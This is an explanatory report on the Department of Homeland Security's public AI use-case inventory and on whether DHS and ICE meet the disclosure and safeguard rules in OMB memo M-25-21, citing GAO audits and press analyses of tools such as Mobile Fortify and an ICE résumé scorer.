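# The DHS AI inventory and federal transparency rules: whether DHS and ICE meet the Trump administration's disclosure standards

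## What is the DHS AI inventory, and why does it exist?

The DHS AI inventory is a public list of how the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses or plans to use artificial intelligence. In *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (21 October 2026), Rachel Levinson-Waldman and Eoghan Stafford charged that DHS and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had failed to meet "even the minimal transparency standards" that the Trump administration set for AI. This charge is narrower than saying the rules are too weak, and anyone can test it by comparing the inventory with the rules.

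DHS is a cabinet department made up of agencies with very different jobs, which it calls components. The Transportation Security Administration screens airline passengers, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency responds to disasters. The two components that matter most here are Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). CBP guards the border and inspects the people and goods that cross it. ICE works mostly inside the country, where one division arrests, detains and deports noncitizens and another investigates crimes such as drug trafficking. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the White House rather than DHS, sets the rules for how federal agencies use AI and tells them what to put in their inventories.

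Each entry in an inventory describes one "use case", a specific purpose for which an agency builds, buys or uses AI, so one product can have two entries. ICE and CBP, for example, each list Mobile Fortify, a phone app that agents use to identify people by face or fingerprint. A third-party website that republishes DHS's data shows the ICE entry, *Mobile Fortify*, as it stood in January 2026. The entry is numbered DHS-2577 and labeled as deployed, computer vision, law enforcement and "high-impact", OMB's term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. ICE writes that the app is meant to help officers in the field confirm who someone is when they have little information, and that it expects the app to make this faster. The app captures a face, fingerprints or an identity document and passes the data to CBP, whose systems return possible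 matches.

ICE then gives a start date (20 May 2025) and a vendor (NEC, which supplies CBP), and confirms that the app handles personal information and has an authority to operate, the formal security sign-off for a government computer system. The last block covers safeguards, including testing, an impact assessment, operator training and a way to appeal. In January 2026, ICE answered each of these with some version of "in progress".

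### The order and the statute

Donald Trump first required federal agencies to publish AI inventories in December 2020, weeks before his first term ended, through Executive Order 13960. The order justifies the requirement on the grounds that the adoption of AI in government "will depend significantly on public trust" (Federal Register, 2020). It gave the council of federal chief information officers 60 days to settle a format. Agencies then had 180 days to list their "non-classified and non-sensitive" uses of AI, current and planned, and had to prepare a new inventory every year. They had to publish each inventory within 120 days of finishing it.

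The inventory was also meant as an internal audit. The same section of the order required agencies to check their existing AI against a set of principles, such as being lawful, accurate and regularly monitored, and to make plans to fix or retire any that fell short.

The order left out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems, research and development, and AI inside ordinary commercial products such as word processors. It also required agencies to publish their inventories only "to the extent practicable" and subject to protections for privacy and sensitive law enforcement information. The law enforcement exception could cover a great deal at DHS, where law enforcement is a large part of the work.

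Congress wrote the inventory into the *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act*, which became law on 23 December 2022 as part of the annual defense authorization act. That made the inventory harder to undo than an executive order, which a later president can revoke. Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025.

The statute's inventory section, *Agency Inventories and Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* (2022), requires the director of OMB to have each agency head prepare and maintain a list of the agency's current and planned AI uses, share it with other agencies, and make it public. The requirement lasts five years. The section keeps the executive order's exceptions for privacy, law enforcement and national security, as well as its exemption for the Defense Department. It also encourages OMB to create a central online directory, partly to help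 companies that want to sell to the government.

The section does not mention vendors, risks, testing or appeals. It lets the director of OMB decide how inventories are published, so nearly all the useful detail in a DHS entry comes from OMB's instructions, and OMB can lengthen or shorten the form. For the current round, those instructions are OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), which is based on the Act, the 2020 order and M-25-21, the April 2025 memorandum that sets the Trump administration's rules for federal AI. The October charge is mostly about OMB's instructions. An agency that published only names and one-line descriptions could come close to satisfying the text of the Act and still fall well short of what OMB asks.

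### From 67 entries to 238

DHS has published an inventory every year since 2022, according to Eric Hysen, then the department's chief AI officer, in *AI at DHS* (2024). The early inventories contained little detail. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025) notes that the 2022 version required only a summary of each product and its stage of development. One entry in this older style, still on the department's website in January 2025, describes a program that identifies themes in employee surveys (DHS, 2025). It consists of a paragraph of description, the technique, the stage of development and an email address.

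They were also unreliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined the two cybersecurity entries on the DHS list and found that one was not AI. GAO reported in February 2024 that DHS did not verify whether its entries were correctly described as AI.

The DHS inventory had 67 entries in 2023, and in December 2024 the department reported 158 active ones. Much of that growth was probably due to better record-keeping. The 2023 total included ideas that were never built and technologies that were not really AI, as Hysen acknowledged, while the 2024 total excluded inactive entries. (New America counted 198 with those included.) Under new reporting rules, OMB wanted more uses disclosed and more detail about each, and the number of data fields rose from 17 to 54. DHS searched its components for unlisted uses, and its AI governance board told them to disclose as many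 as possible, even where some details had to stay secret. The department also merged nearly identical entries, which lowered the count.

The additional fields did not always provide more information. New America found that three of the most important questions, covering adverse impacts, disparities between demographic groups and appeals, were blank in 90 percent of cases. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, which reviewed the same list, found that CBP used the same paragraph about risks for every tool that affected rights or safety, except those for which DHS had asked for more time to comply. In that paragraph, CBP said that it had identified and mitigated the risks, and that the details might be too sensitive to publish. The article still ranked DHS ahead of other agencies on transparency.

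DHS revised its 2024 inventory in July 2025, according to *DHS Artificial Intelligence Efforts Sustain Momentum and Funding* (2025), from the market-research service GovWin IQ. On 28 January 2026, DHS published its 2025 inventory, the first that any agency had completed under Trump. *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), from the federal technology news site FedScoop, sorts the active uses by impact level into groups of 51, 108 and 46, for a total of 205, and reports an increase of nearly 37 percent since July. That implies DHS had about 150 active uses in July, slightly fewer than in December 2024, so the growth seems to have come almost entirely in the second half of 2025.

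The full list has more than 205 entries. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 238 and described them all as "being deployed". That description is too broad, because an entry can also be in pre-deployment, in a pilot or retired, according to the *Glossary* on the website that republishes the data. Even an "active" entry may be a tool that no officer has used yet.

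ICE accounts for most of the growth. It added 25 uses in about six months. In January 2025, DHS's web page *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) listed 27 entries for ICE and 75 for CBP, including inactive ones. A year later, Nextgov found 51 for ICE and 83 for CBP. The whole department's list grew by about 40 entries over that year, and 24 of them were ICE's.

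Law enforcement is the largest category, with 86 of the 238 entries. CBP has 49 of those, ICE has 29, and the rest of the department has eight.

The DHS inventory is long by federal standards. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, an average of about 64 each, and DHS has nearly four times that average. These counts don't measure how much an agency relies on AI, because an app that agents use every day to scan people's faces counts as one entry, the same as a coding assistant.

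### What the public learns from it

Months before DHS listed Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app, the technology news site 404 Media revealed that ICE was using it but could not establish whose technology it ran on. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reported that the January 2026 inventory listed NEC as the vendor. That inventory was also the first to list Palantir, a data-analysis company that people had long assumed was a DHS supplier. Three of ICE's new entries were Palantir products. One of them, ELITE, uses generative AI to help deportation officers extract information from documents such as rap sheets and warrants. The inventory also showed that ICE had started using OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants' resumes.

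A complete list also lets readers count AI uses, which scattered news stories do not. In the spring of 2025, Immigration Impact counted 16 entries from DHS's immigration agencies that involved face recognition or face capture.

The Hurricane Score shows how much the inventory can reveal over time. ICE began using this model in February 2019 to score, from one to five, how likely noncitizens it monitors outside detention were to abscond. ICE told its officers to treat the score as one factor among many. The Biden administration's rules required DHS to bring the tool up to standard by December 2024 or shut it down, and the review found that ICE had not tested it enough for bias. Hysen's staff worked with ICE to compare scores with what people later did, across age, gender and country of origin, and concluded that the model was not biased. Outsiders have only DHS's word for that result, and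 Just Security pointed out that it left the tool's other risks unaddressed, such as high scores for people who would not have absconded. In July 2026 DHS posted a revised inventory that listed the Hurricane Score as retired, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

Other ways to learn about DHS's use of AI are slower or patchier. DHS publishes privacy impact assessments for many of its programs, but these do not consistently mention AI. Advocacy groups can sue for records under the Freedom of Information Act. Three did, and Lawfare reported that the documents showed ICE running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. So the inventory is incomplete too. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies AI at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that it gives a sense of what DHS is "willing and/or able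 to reveal".

Disclosure matters more at ICE than at most agencies because an error in one of its tools can lead to someone's detention, while an error in software that analyzes employee surveys can be fixed by rereading the survey. Mobile Fortify, a face-scanning app, draws on government databases that hold more than 1.2 billion face images. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that agents have pulled images from them while detaining suspected undocumented immigrants and American protesters. Someone held because of a false match may never find out that software was involved. A lawyer who wants to challenge the match, or a member of Congress who wants to know the error rate, first has to know that the tool exists and who made it.

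Courts are the usual check on detention, but that check was under strain in early 2026. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (2026) discusses the new inventory alongside a federal judge's list of 96 court orders that ICE had violated in 74 cases. The list bears on how far the public can rely on courts alone to catch an AI tool's mistakes, although it was not about AI.

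DHS has good reasons to withhold some information. A smuggler who knew how a surveillance tower distinguishes people from animals could try to fool it, and both the 2020 order and the statute allow that kind of secrecy. Knowing whether ICE has finished an impact assessment would probably be less useful to a smuggler. Hysen, writing for the department in 2024, thought the sensitivity of its work was a reason for more openness and called it "critical" that DHS's use of AI be transparent.

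## What do the Trump administration's rules require DHS to disclose?

The rules are in two documents. The first is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, known as M-25-21, which OMB director Russell Vought issued on 3 April 2025. It lists the safeguards that agencies must apply to their riskier uses of AI and gives them a year to comply. The second, OMB's reporting guidance for the 2025 inventories, lists the questions agencies must answer about each use and the deadlines for answering them.

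Only part of M-25-21 is about disclosure. An agency has to test a high-impact tool, for example, but it does not have to publish the results. DHS could therefore break the disclosure rules even if it tested its tools well. It could also answer every inventory question truthfully while officers used an untested tool.

The memo covers both new and existing AI, including tools an agency builds itself and tools contractors run for it. Even a statistical model with a handful of variables is covered, but software that only follows rules written by people is not. The safeguards apply only to high-impact uses.

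### Which uses are high-impact?

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for what an agency decides or does, and the result has a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on at least one of six things:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
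- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information

Vought explicitly says that a tool can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. But he does not define "a principal basis", and DHS and its critics disagree about how much an officer has to rely on a tool before it becomes one.

M-25-21 also lists 15 categories of AI that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Five of them are most relevant to this report.

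The broadest of the five categories is law enforcement, in section 6(j). It covers tools that identify suspects, forecast crime, match faces or fingerprints, monitor social media, apply digital forensics, track private vehicles over time or follow a person's location. It also covers risk scores for individuals and predictions that bear on bail, parole or detention before trial. Law enforcement is the largest group in the DHS inventory, so this category probably covers a large share of ICE's and CBP's uses of AI. It does not cover every use, and would probably exclude, for example, software that helps an officer draft a routine report.

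Section 6(k) covers risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter or stay in the country, including those for asylum, detention and travel approval. The Hurricane Score, ICE's retired model for predicting which noncitizens would abscond, fits this description well, and ICE labeled it high-impact.

Section 6(l) covers "one-to-many" biometric identification in places open to the public. One-to-many identification means searching a whole database for a match to one face, rather than checking a traveler's face against the photo in her own passport. The passport check may still fall under 6(j) if an officer does it for law enforcement purposes.

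The other two have less to do with surveillance. Section 6(n) covers decisions about federal jobs, from screening applicants to firing employees. Section 6(o) covers translation when a person's answers are legally binding or directly inform an agency's decision. ICE has a high-impact translation tool for immigration interviews, according to FedScoop. The label fits because a mistranslated answer could damage someone's case, and the person might never know.

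An official can rebut the presumption by documenting that a particular use does not meet the definition and notifying the agency's chief AI officer. The chief AI officer must track these determinations and give them to OMB on request, and may overrule them at any time. While a determination stands, the agency does not have to apply the safeguards to that use.

Section 6 presumes that AI is high-impact if it belongs to a listed category and "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. Read literally, this requires an official to settle the main question before the presumption applies, which would make the presumption almost redundant. It makes more sense to read belonging to a category as enough to trigger the documentation requirement, because the memo's main text requires written documentation before an agency exempts any use "in these categories". DHS seems to read it this way too, since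 in January 2026 it labeled 46 active uses "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", as FedScoop reported.

### The seven minimum practices

An agency must follow seven minimum practices for every high-impact use. The first is testing before deployment. The tests must reflect what the agency expects to happen in the real world, and the agency must also plan how to reduce the risks. Agencies often buy AI without access to the underlying model or its data, and they must then test it from the outside, for instance by sending it queries and checking the answers.

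The second is an impact assessment, which the agency must complete before deployment and update over time. It must explain what the tool is for and how it improves on the existing process, and cover data quality, costs, and possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. It must also describe any information in the data about groups protected by discrimination law. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool then reviews the assessment, and a named official signs it to accept the risk. M-25-21 does not require the agency to publish any of this.

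Third, the agency must monitor the tool once it is in use. This includes periodic human review to catch problems that testing missed, such as violations of privacy law or changes in how officers use the tool. Fourth, it must regularly train the tool's operators on that specific system so that they know how to interpret its output.

The fifth practice is human oversight, including a fail-safe "when practicable" to limit the damage if the system goes wrong. The sixth is an appeals process, which must let people affected by an AI-enabled decision get a timely human review and contest the outcome, "when appropriate". An agency can adapt an existing one. Finally, agencies must give users and the public a way to comment on the tool where appropriate, such as a survey or a public hearing.

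These qualifiers give agencies a lot of discretion. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025), a law review article that compares the Biden and Trump rules, distinguishes strict requirements, such as testing, from practices that agencies apply only where they think it appropriate. This discretion matters most to the public when it covers appeals. DHS has already marked appeals "not applicable" for one high-impact screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration.

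### The April 2026 deadline and the exceptions

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to put the seven practices in place and document them. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". This duty covers only the AI functionality, so the agency can keep the rest of the system, such as the database the AI searched.

M-25-21 exempts pilot programs that meet four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration. The chief AI officer must certify it and keep a central record of the certification. People who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in or out "when possible", with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

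The memo sets no maximum size or length for a pilot, so the chief AI officer has considerable discretion. But an agency cannot turn an established program into a pilot just by relabeling it. An ICE tool that captures and analyzes license plates had been operational since September 2025, but FedScoop found that ICE listed it as a pilot again, without giving a reason, in the updated inventory DHS posted in July 2026. Whether the exemption applies depends on how widely ICE was using the tool and whether the chief AI officer had certified it.

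The other exception is a waiver, which excuses a particular tool from one or more of the practices. Only the chief AI officer can grant one, after a written risk assessment specific to that tool and its setting. The officer must find that following the practice would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground is easier to imagine at ICE, where an official might argue that pausing a tool to finish testing would disrupt an operation. The chief AI officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid.

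### What DHS has to publish

DHS must adopt the safeguards, report on them in the inventory, and explain any exemptions. It can meet one of these duties and fail another, so anyone claiming that it "broke the rules" needs to specify which duty it failed.

The inventory has the earliest deadlines. OMB required agencies to submit their 2025 inventories by 22 December 2025 and publish them by 28 January 2026, in plain language and a machine-readable format. Agencies can group 20 common uses of commercial AI, such as transcribing meetings and generating code, unless a particular use is high-impact. They must list all other uses individually, with limited exceptions, and include any use they are unsure about.

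The form has 23 general fields, but not all apply to every use. They cover the tool's purpose, outputs, vendor, start date and training data, and whether it handles personal information. There are also fields for a link to any public privacy impact assessment and for the demographic variables the tool uses.

A further nine fields deal with risk. They correspond closely to the minimum practices, except that the impact assessment gets three of them.

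| Minimum practice | What the agency must report | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Whether it tested the tool before deployment | Multiple choice |
| Impact assessment | Whether it completed one | Multiple choice |
| Impact assessment | The tool's potential impacts, and how the agency identified them | Free text |
| Impact assessment | Whether there was an independent review | Multiple choice |
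| Monitoring | Whether it has a process for detecting adverse impacts | Multiple choice |
| Training | Whether operators get sufficient and regular training | Multiple choice |
| Human oversight | Whether the tool has an appropriate fail-safe | Multiple choice |
| Appeals | Whether affected people can contest the outcome | Multiple choice |
| Feedback | How it consulted users and the public | Checklist |

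Only one of the nine requires an explanation in the agency's own words. From the other eight, the public learns whether a safeguard exists but not how good it is. An agency could report that it had tested a face-matching tool without revealing how often the tool was wrong. Friedler and Selbst point out that Canada goes further and has its agencies publish their impact assessments.

These nine risk fields are mandatory only for uses that are both fully deployed and high-impact. DHS can leave them blank for a tool that is in development, in a pilot or retired, or that an official has determined is not high-impact. A blank is therefore not always a violation, and anyone checking for missing answers has to look first at how DHS labeled the tool's stage and impact. When DHS changes either label, it can also stop reporting on the tool's safeguards.

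OMB told agencies that after publishing their inventories in January, they must update them "as appropriate" to reflect compliance with the 3 April deadline for the safeguards. DHS posted its update in July 2026, and FedScoop described it as months late. That criticism is reasonable, since a July update did little for people who wanted to know in April which tools had passed. But DHS can argue that it met the letter of the requirement, because OMB gave no date for posting the revised inventory.

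Section 4(a)(iv) of M-25-21 requires each agency to explain its exemptions by publishing a summary of every determination and waiver, with the justification, to the extent that law and government-wide policy allow. If an agency has none, it must say so publicly. The deadline was also 3 April 2026.

OMB requires agencies to post summaries of waivers on their AI web pages. If a waiver concerns a use that the agency has withheld from the public list, the agency must still count it in its published totals. OMB's guidance has no such instructions for determinations. An agency can disclose that it made a determination in the form's field for whether a use is high-impact, but the form has no field for the reason.

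DHS could cite this gap in its defense. Vought promised detailed instructions for the summaries, but OMB's reporting guidance does not provide them for determinations. However, an agency can give a reason without a template, and the memo itself requires publication.

DHS can also publish reasons without a template, as it did for ELITE, the Palantir tool that helps deportation officers search records. It explained that ELITE's outputs "are limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for decisions. But DHS does not give reasons consistently. In the July 2026 update, it gave a reason for downgrading a visa database tool from high-impact, but FedScoop found none for a CBP app that travelers use to verify their identity. M-25-21 requires DHS to release that reason unless a law prevents it.

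### An example: ICE's résumé-screening tool

In January 2026, the month DHS published the inventory, ICE began using its "AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool", which scored applicants with GPT-4. According to FedScoop, ICE labeled the tool high-impact and reported that the testing, impact assessment, independent review and monitoring plan were unfinished.

ICE had to list the tool individually because hiring is not among the 20 common uses that agencies can report as a group. It also had to presume that the tool was high-impact, since section 6(n) lists pre-employment screening and hiring. An official could have tried to rebut that presumption by documenting that recruiters read every résumé and gave the score little weight. If that had succeeded, ICE would not have had to complete the seven safeguards, but DHS would have had to publish a summary of the reasoning. Instead, ICE accepted the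 high-impact label, so all seven safeguards applied.

If ICE had no access to GPT-4's internal workings, it could have tested the tool by giving it sample résumés and checking the scores. The impact assessment would have compared the tool with ICE's existing way of screening applicants. Recruiters would have needed training on what the scores meant, and rejected applicants would have needed a way, where appropriate, to have a person review the decision.

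Police1's *AI screening error led to ICE hires being deployed while undertrained* cites law enforcement sources who said that an AI tool at ICE had misread the word "officer" in résumés as evidence of police experience, which put some recruits into a shortened training program. It is unclear whether this was the same tool, but a trial run on real résumés might well have caught an error like that.

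M-25-21 can be read as either forbidding or allowing ICE to start using the tool before it had finished the tests. The memo requires an impact assessment "before deploying any high-impact AI use case", which suggests that ICE was in breach from the first day. But it also gives agencies until April 2026 to document the practices, and OMB describes that date as the deadline for implementing them. The text probably supports the more lenient reading better, though that reading makes more sense for tools that agencies were already using in April 2025 than for one that ICE launched nine months later, when the rules had already been issued.

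Because the tool was deployed and high-impact, ICE had to fill in all nine risk fields in January. It could answer "in progress" if that was true.

By 3 April, ICE had to finish the safeguards, obtain a waiver, qualify for the pilot exemption or stop using the tool. A waiver would have been hard to justify on safety grounds, since testing a résumé scorer endangers nobody. But ICE was hiring quickly, so it might have argued that a pause would impede critical operations. If a waiver had been granted, DHS would have had to publish a summary of it by the same date.

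ICE listed the tool as retired in the July 2026 update, FedScoop reported. ICE may have dropped the tool because it could not bring it up to standard, which is how the rules are supposed to work. But OMB's form has a field for a use's start date and none for its end date. ICE complied with the duty to stop if it switched the tool off by 3 April, but not if it kept using the tool into May with the tests unfinished and no waiver. Retired uses are also exempt from the risk fields, so the form does not require ICE to disclose whether it ever completed the tests.

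### What the Biden rules required

Levinson-Waldman and Stafford called the Trump administration's transparency standards "minimal", and comparing them with the Biden-era rules they replaced helps explain why. OMB director Shalanda Young issued those rules, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), in March 2024.

Vought kept most of its structure, including the presumed categories, the chief AI officers, the impact assessments and the duty to stop using AI that does not comply. The requirement to publish a summary of each determination and waiver is almost word for word the same. Friedler and Selbst found this continuity more striking than the changes, even though the new memo is about a third shorter. (Friedler contributed to the Biden version.)

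Much of what M-25-21 cut concerned what individuals could find out or demand. M-24-10 required agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, subject to other laws and policies. Agencies also had to offer a human alternative where practicable, except in criminal investigations. M-25-21 requires neither the notice nor the alternative. Under the earlier rules, ICE would generally have had to tell applicants when its résumé tool led to their rejection.

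M-24-10 also required agencies to check whether a tool worked worse for some demographic groups and to reduce harmful disparities. M-25-21 still requires them to consider civil rights and unlawful discrimination, but it no longer uses the words "equity" and "bias". Friedler and Selbst acknowledge that some of the cuts could be simple editing, but they think the weakening was probably intentional. They point out that Trump has also rejected "disparate impact", the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects even if it formally treats everyone the same. Much of the concern about bias in AI is about such effects. For example, a résumé scorer that doesn't use an applicant's sex might still give women lower scores because of gaps in employment.

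The older rules were also stricter about exemptions. Only the chief AI officer could decide that a presumed use did not qualify, and had to base the decision on a documented risk assessment and report it to OMB within 30 days. Now another "appropriate agency official" can decide. The older presumption was broader, covering AI that would "control or significantly influence" a listed decision, and its immigration category included forecasting migration and monitoring people's location. Agencies also had to publish totals for uses missing from the public inventory, including how many affected rights or safety and whether they complied.

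Not every change loosened the rules. M-25-21 states the grounds for a waiver in the same words as Young's earlier memo, and it does not keep that memo's option for agencies to ask OMB for up to an extra year to comply. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, correctly identifies the pilot exemption as new but wrongly describes the grounds for a waiver as more permissive than before.

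## What did the October 2026 analysis find, and do government auditors agree?

In October 2026, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued that DHS and ICE had fallen short of the Trump administration's own transparency standards and that the inventory gives the public too little detail to judge the risks and effects of particular tools, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The story also reports that GAO, Congress's auditor, found in February 2026 that DHS's January inventory contained the required information. GAO's finding is evidence against the first criticism, but only for requirements due by February, and it has almost no bearing on the second.

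The two complaints call for different remedies. OMB or Congress could strengthen rules that require too little disclosure, but adding requirements may achieve little if DHS ignores the ones it already has. The article's title refers to the "limits" of federal AI transparency law, which suggests that Levinson-Waldman and Stafford think both that the rules are weak and that DHS broke them.

Critics of DHS don't all describe the rules this way. A month earlier, Emily Froude, a research analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, wrote in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026) that the administration's policy calls for "strong disclosure standards" where AI drives decisions about people's rights and safety. She was giving her personal view. The disagreement may come from M-25-21, which is stricter about safeguards than about disclosure. Froude mainly objected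 that DHS avoids the high-impact label by pointing out that a person reviews the AI's output, a defense she considers a fallacy.

### Just Security's view of the previous inventory

Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, had published much the same complaint in early 2025 in a review of the inventory DHS released in December 2024. New America attributes that review to the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute.

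Just Security's early 2025 review was much less critical than the October 2026 analysis. It called the growth of the list "a significant achievement" and thought the new version had cleared up inconsistencies in the old one. It also said the inventory "technically complies" with OMB's requirement for plain-language documentation, but considered that requirement vague. Its main complaint was that DHS could satisfy the requirement while revealing little. In October 2026, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford accused DHS of failing to meet the standard, even though the Trump administration had dropped several of the Biden-era requirements.

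Much of the early-2025 review was about which tools DHS thought needed safeguards. The Biden rules, which were still in force, applied safeguards to "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. Like the current high-impact label, these labels depended on the phrase "a principal basis". Just Security read the phrase to mean an important factor, though not necessarily the main one. DHS seemed to read it more narrowly. It first presumed that every use of AI in immigration affected rights, then withdrew the label in many cases and ended up with 39 uses labeled rights- or safety-impacting. New America reports that the share of the department's AI uses with these labels fell from 33 percent to 20 percent.

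One of the tools DHS left out was a CBP system that detects movement at the border and distinguishes people from animals and vehicles. DHS's reason was that an agent reviews the output before deciding what to do. Just Security replied that the tool's whole purpose is to set off events that lead agents to find and detain people. DHS also left out a translation tool that ICE was developing for conversations with people who don't speak English. DHS said that ICE would not rely on it alone for anything vital to a person's rights or benefits. Just Security pointed out that ICE staff would probably use it to explain rights and deadlines, and a person who misses a deadline can lose a right.

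The inventory that DHS posted in July 2026 supports the objection to the translation tool. In it, ICE lists what appears to be the same tool as high-impact. A policy lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the entry "is what a good disclosure looks like".

Other parts of the argument are weaker. Just Security also objected to DHS's decision on a language model that trains officers to interview refugees, because the model might pass on biases from its training data. That could happen, but a training exercise is hardly a principal basis for the decision in any particular refugee's case. Just Security argued more broadly that nearly everything about DHS's immigration operations affects rights, so any AI used in them should get basic safeguards. That is a reasonable proposal for a new rule, but it isn't evidence that DHS misread the existing one, which was about how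 much a decision depends on the AI.

The review's other main complaint was that DHS explained too little about the tools it did label. CBP's standard explanation was that details of the risks might be too sensitive to publish. Just Security examined that claim for CBP One, a phone app for people seeking asylum at the border. Lawmakers and DHS's own inspector general had already criticized the app publicly. It worked in only three languages, often glitched and failed to recognize darker-skinned migrants. DHS had also published a detailed privacy assessment of the app's AI a few months earlier, so it is hard to see what CBP still needed to keep secret.

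Even a fuller entry could be unclear. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the DHS component that handles visa and citizenship applications, listed a tool called ARGOS, which searches public data for signs of fraud by companies that use the government's system for checking workers' immigration status. The agency disclosed that ARGOS performed unevenly across industries and could miss sarcasm, among other risks, but it described its remedies in phrases such as "fine-tuning data balancing". Just Security asked what bias the agency was monitoring for and at what threshold it would act.

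DHS had also obtained extra time to bring five tools up to standard, and the inventory gave the end date of each extension but not the reason for it. Just Security called on DHS to explain why each tool could not meet the deadline and why it was too important to switch off in the meantime. It also called on the department to describe any AI in its privacy impact assessments and to publish the shorter internal reviews it uses to decide whether a program needs a full assessment.

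### What GAO found before 2026

GAO has examined the DHS inventory in two audits. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covered the inventories of 23 civilian agencies, 20 of which reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of the 20 gave complete information about every use. The other 15, including DHS, had gaps or errors in their inventories, and some inventories lacked basic facts such as a tool's stage of development.

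GAO recommended that DHS include "all the required information, at minimum" in its AI inventory and ensure that its data followed the instructions. DHS agreed, and in March 2024 it submitted its 2023 inventory as evidence of progress, but GAO found that gaps remained. The recommendation was still open in July 2025, when GAO wrote to the department's chief information officer (*Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations*, 2025). DHS had published its much fuller 2024 inventory by then, but GAO didn't explain in the letter whether it had found fault with the new inventory or had yet to check it.

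The same audit made another, more demanding recommendation after GAO found that DHS had no plan to fix or retire AI that did not meet the principles in the 2020 executive order. DHS expected to finish the work by the end of January 2025, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open six months later.

GAO's second audit, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), examined a much smaller part of the list in more depth and found that one of the two cybersecurity entries was not AI. Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’* (2024) reports that the mislabeled tool, Automated Scoring and Feedback, modeled cybersecurity threats, and quotes GAO's view that the mistake "raises questions about the overall reliability" of the inventory. Two entries are far too few to estimate an error rate for the whole list. DHS's failure to verify its entries was a more worrying problem,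 which the department acknowledged and agreed to correct.

GAO then examined the entry that was AI, a tool that detects personal information so that DHS does not share it unnecessarily. It compared DHS's management of the tool with 11 practices from GAO's framework for responsible AI. DHS had fully implemented four and partly implemented five. It had not implemented the other two, documenting where the data used to develop the tool came from and assessing whether that data was reliable. GAO also recommended that DHS document how it tested the tool's performance, including its limitations, and set a schedule for monitoring it.

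Judging an AI tool takes roughly this kind of review. The auditors needed to interview officials and read internal documents to do it, so a member of the public with only the inventory entry could not have done the same. Neither audit examined an ICE or CBP enforcement tool this way.

### The February 2026 finding

EconoTimes doesn't name the GAO document behind the February finding, so the finding's exact scope is uncertain. The document was probably GAO's follow-up to its 2023 recommendation, since the wording is almost the same and that recommendation was still open seven months earlier. If so, the finding counts in DHS's favor, because GAO had rejected the department's earlier evidence and had little reason to be lenient after waiting more than two years.

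Still, GAO's finding was about the information in the filing. As EconoTimes notes, it did not establish whether any tool works or how it affects people. GAO may not even have required the safeguards to exist. In January, for example, FedScoop found that ICE had yet to identify the potential impacts of Mobile Fortify, its face-scanning app. If GAO accepted entries like this one, it was checking that DHS had answered, even if the answer was that the work was not done. That would have been a fair way to check the form in February, before the April deadline for the safeguards.

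A finding about the information in the list also does not show that the list is complete. The DHS inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, had earlier found that DHS left 66 uses in its internal inventory off the public one without formal justification, according to EconoTimes.

### Which test do the rules apply?

OMB's reporting guidance requires agencies to fill in specific fields, and GAO seems to have checked for roughly that. Anyone who claims the January inventory as a whole lacked required information therefore has to explain why GAO concluded otherwise.

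But the rules also required things that GAO could not have checked in February, such as the summaries of determinations and waivers due by 3 April. FedScoop found that in January DHS had given a reason for most of its 46 determinations, usually that the tool only supports a decision. DHS could argue that these short explanations were enough, but it can't defend an entry with no reason unless a law or government-wide policy prevents it from publishing one. So GAO's view of the January filing and Levinson-Waldman and Stafford's view that DHS broke the rules later in the year could both be right.

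Their other complaint has less support in the rules, which do not require agencies to publish error rates or test results. In its June 2026 update, for example, DHS reported that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" for Mobile Fortify. EconoTimes found no monitoring results or performance rate in the entry. DHS's answer tells the public very little about how well the app works, but it does answer OMB's question, which was multiple choice.

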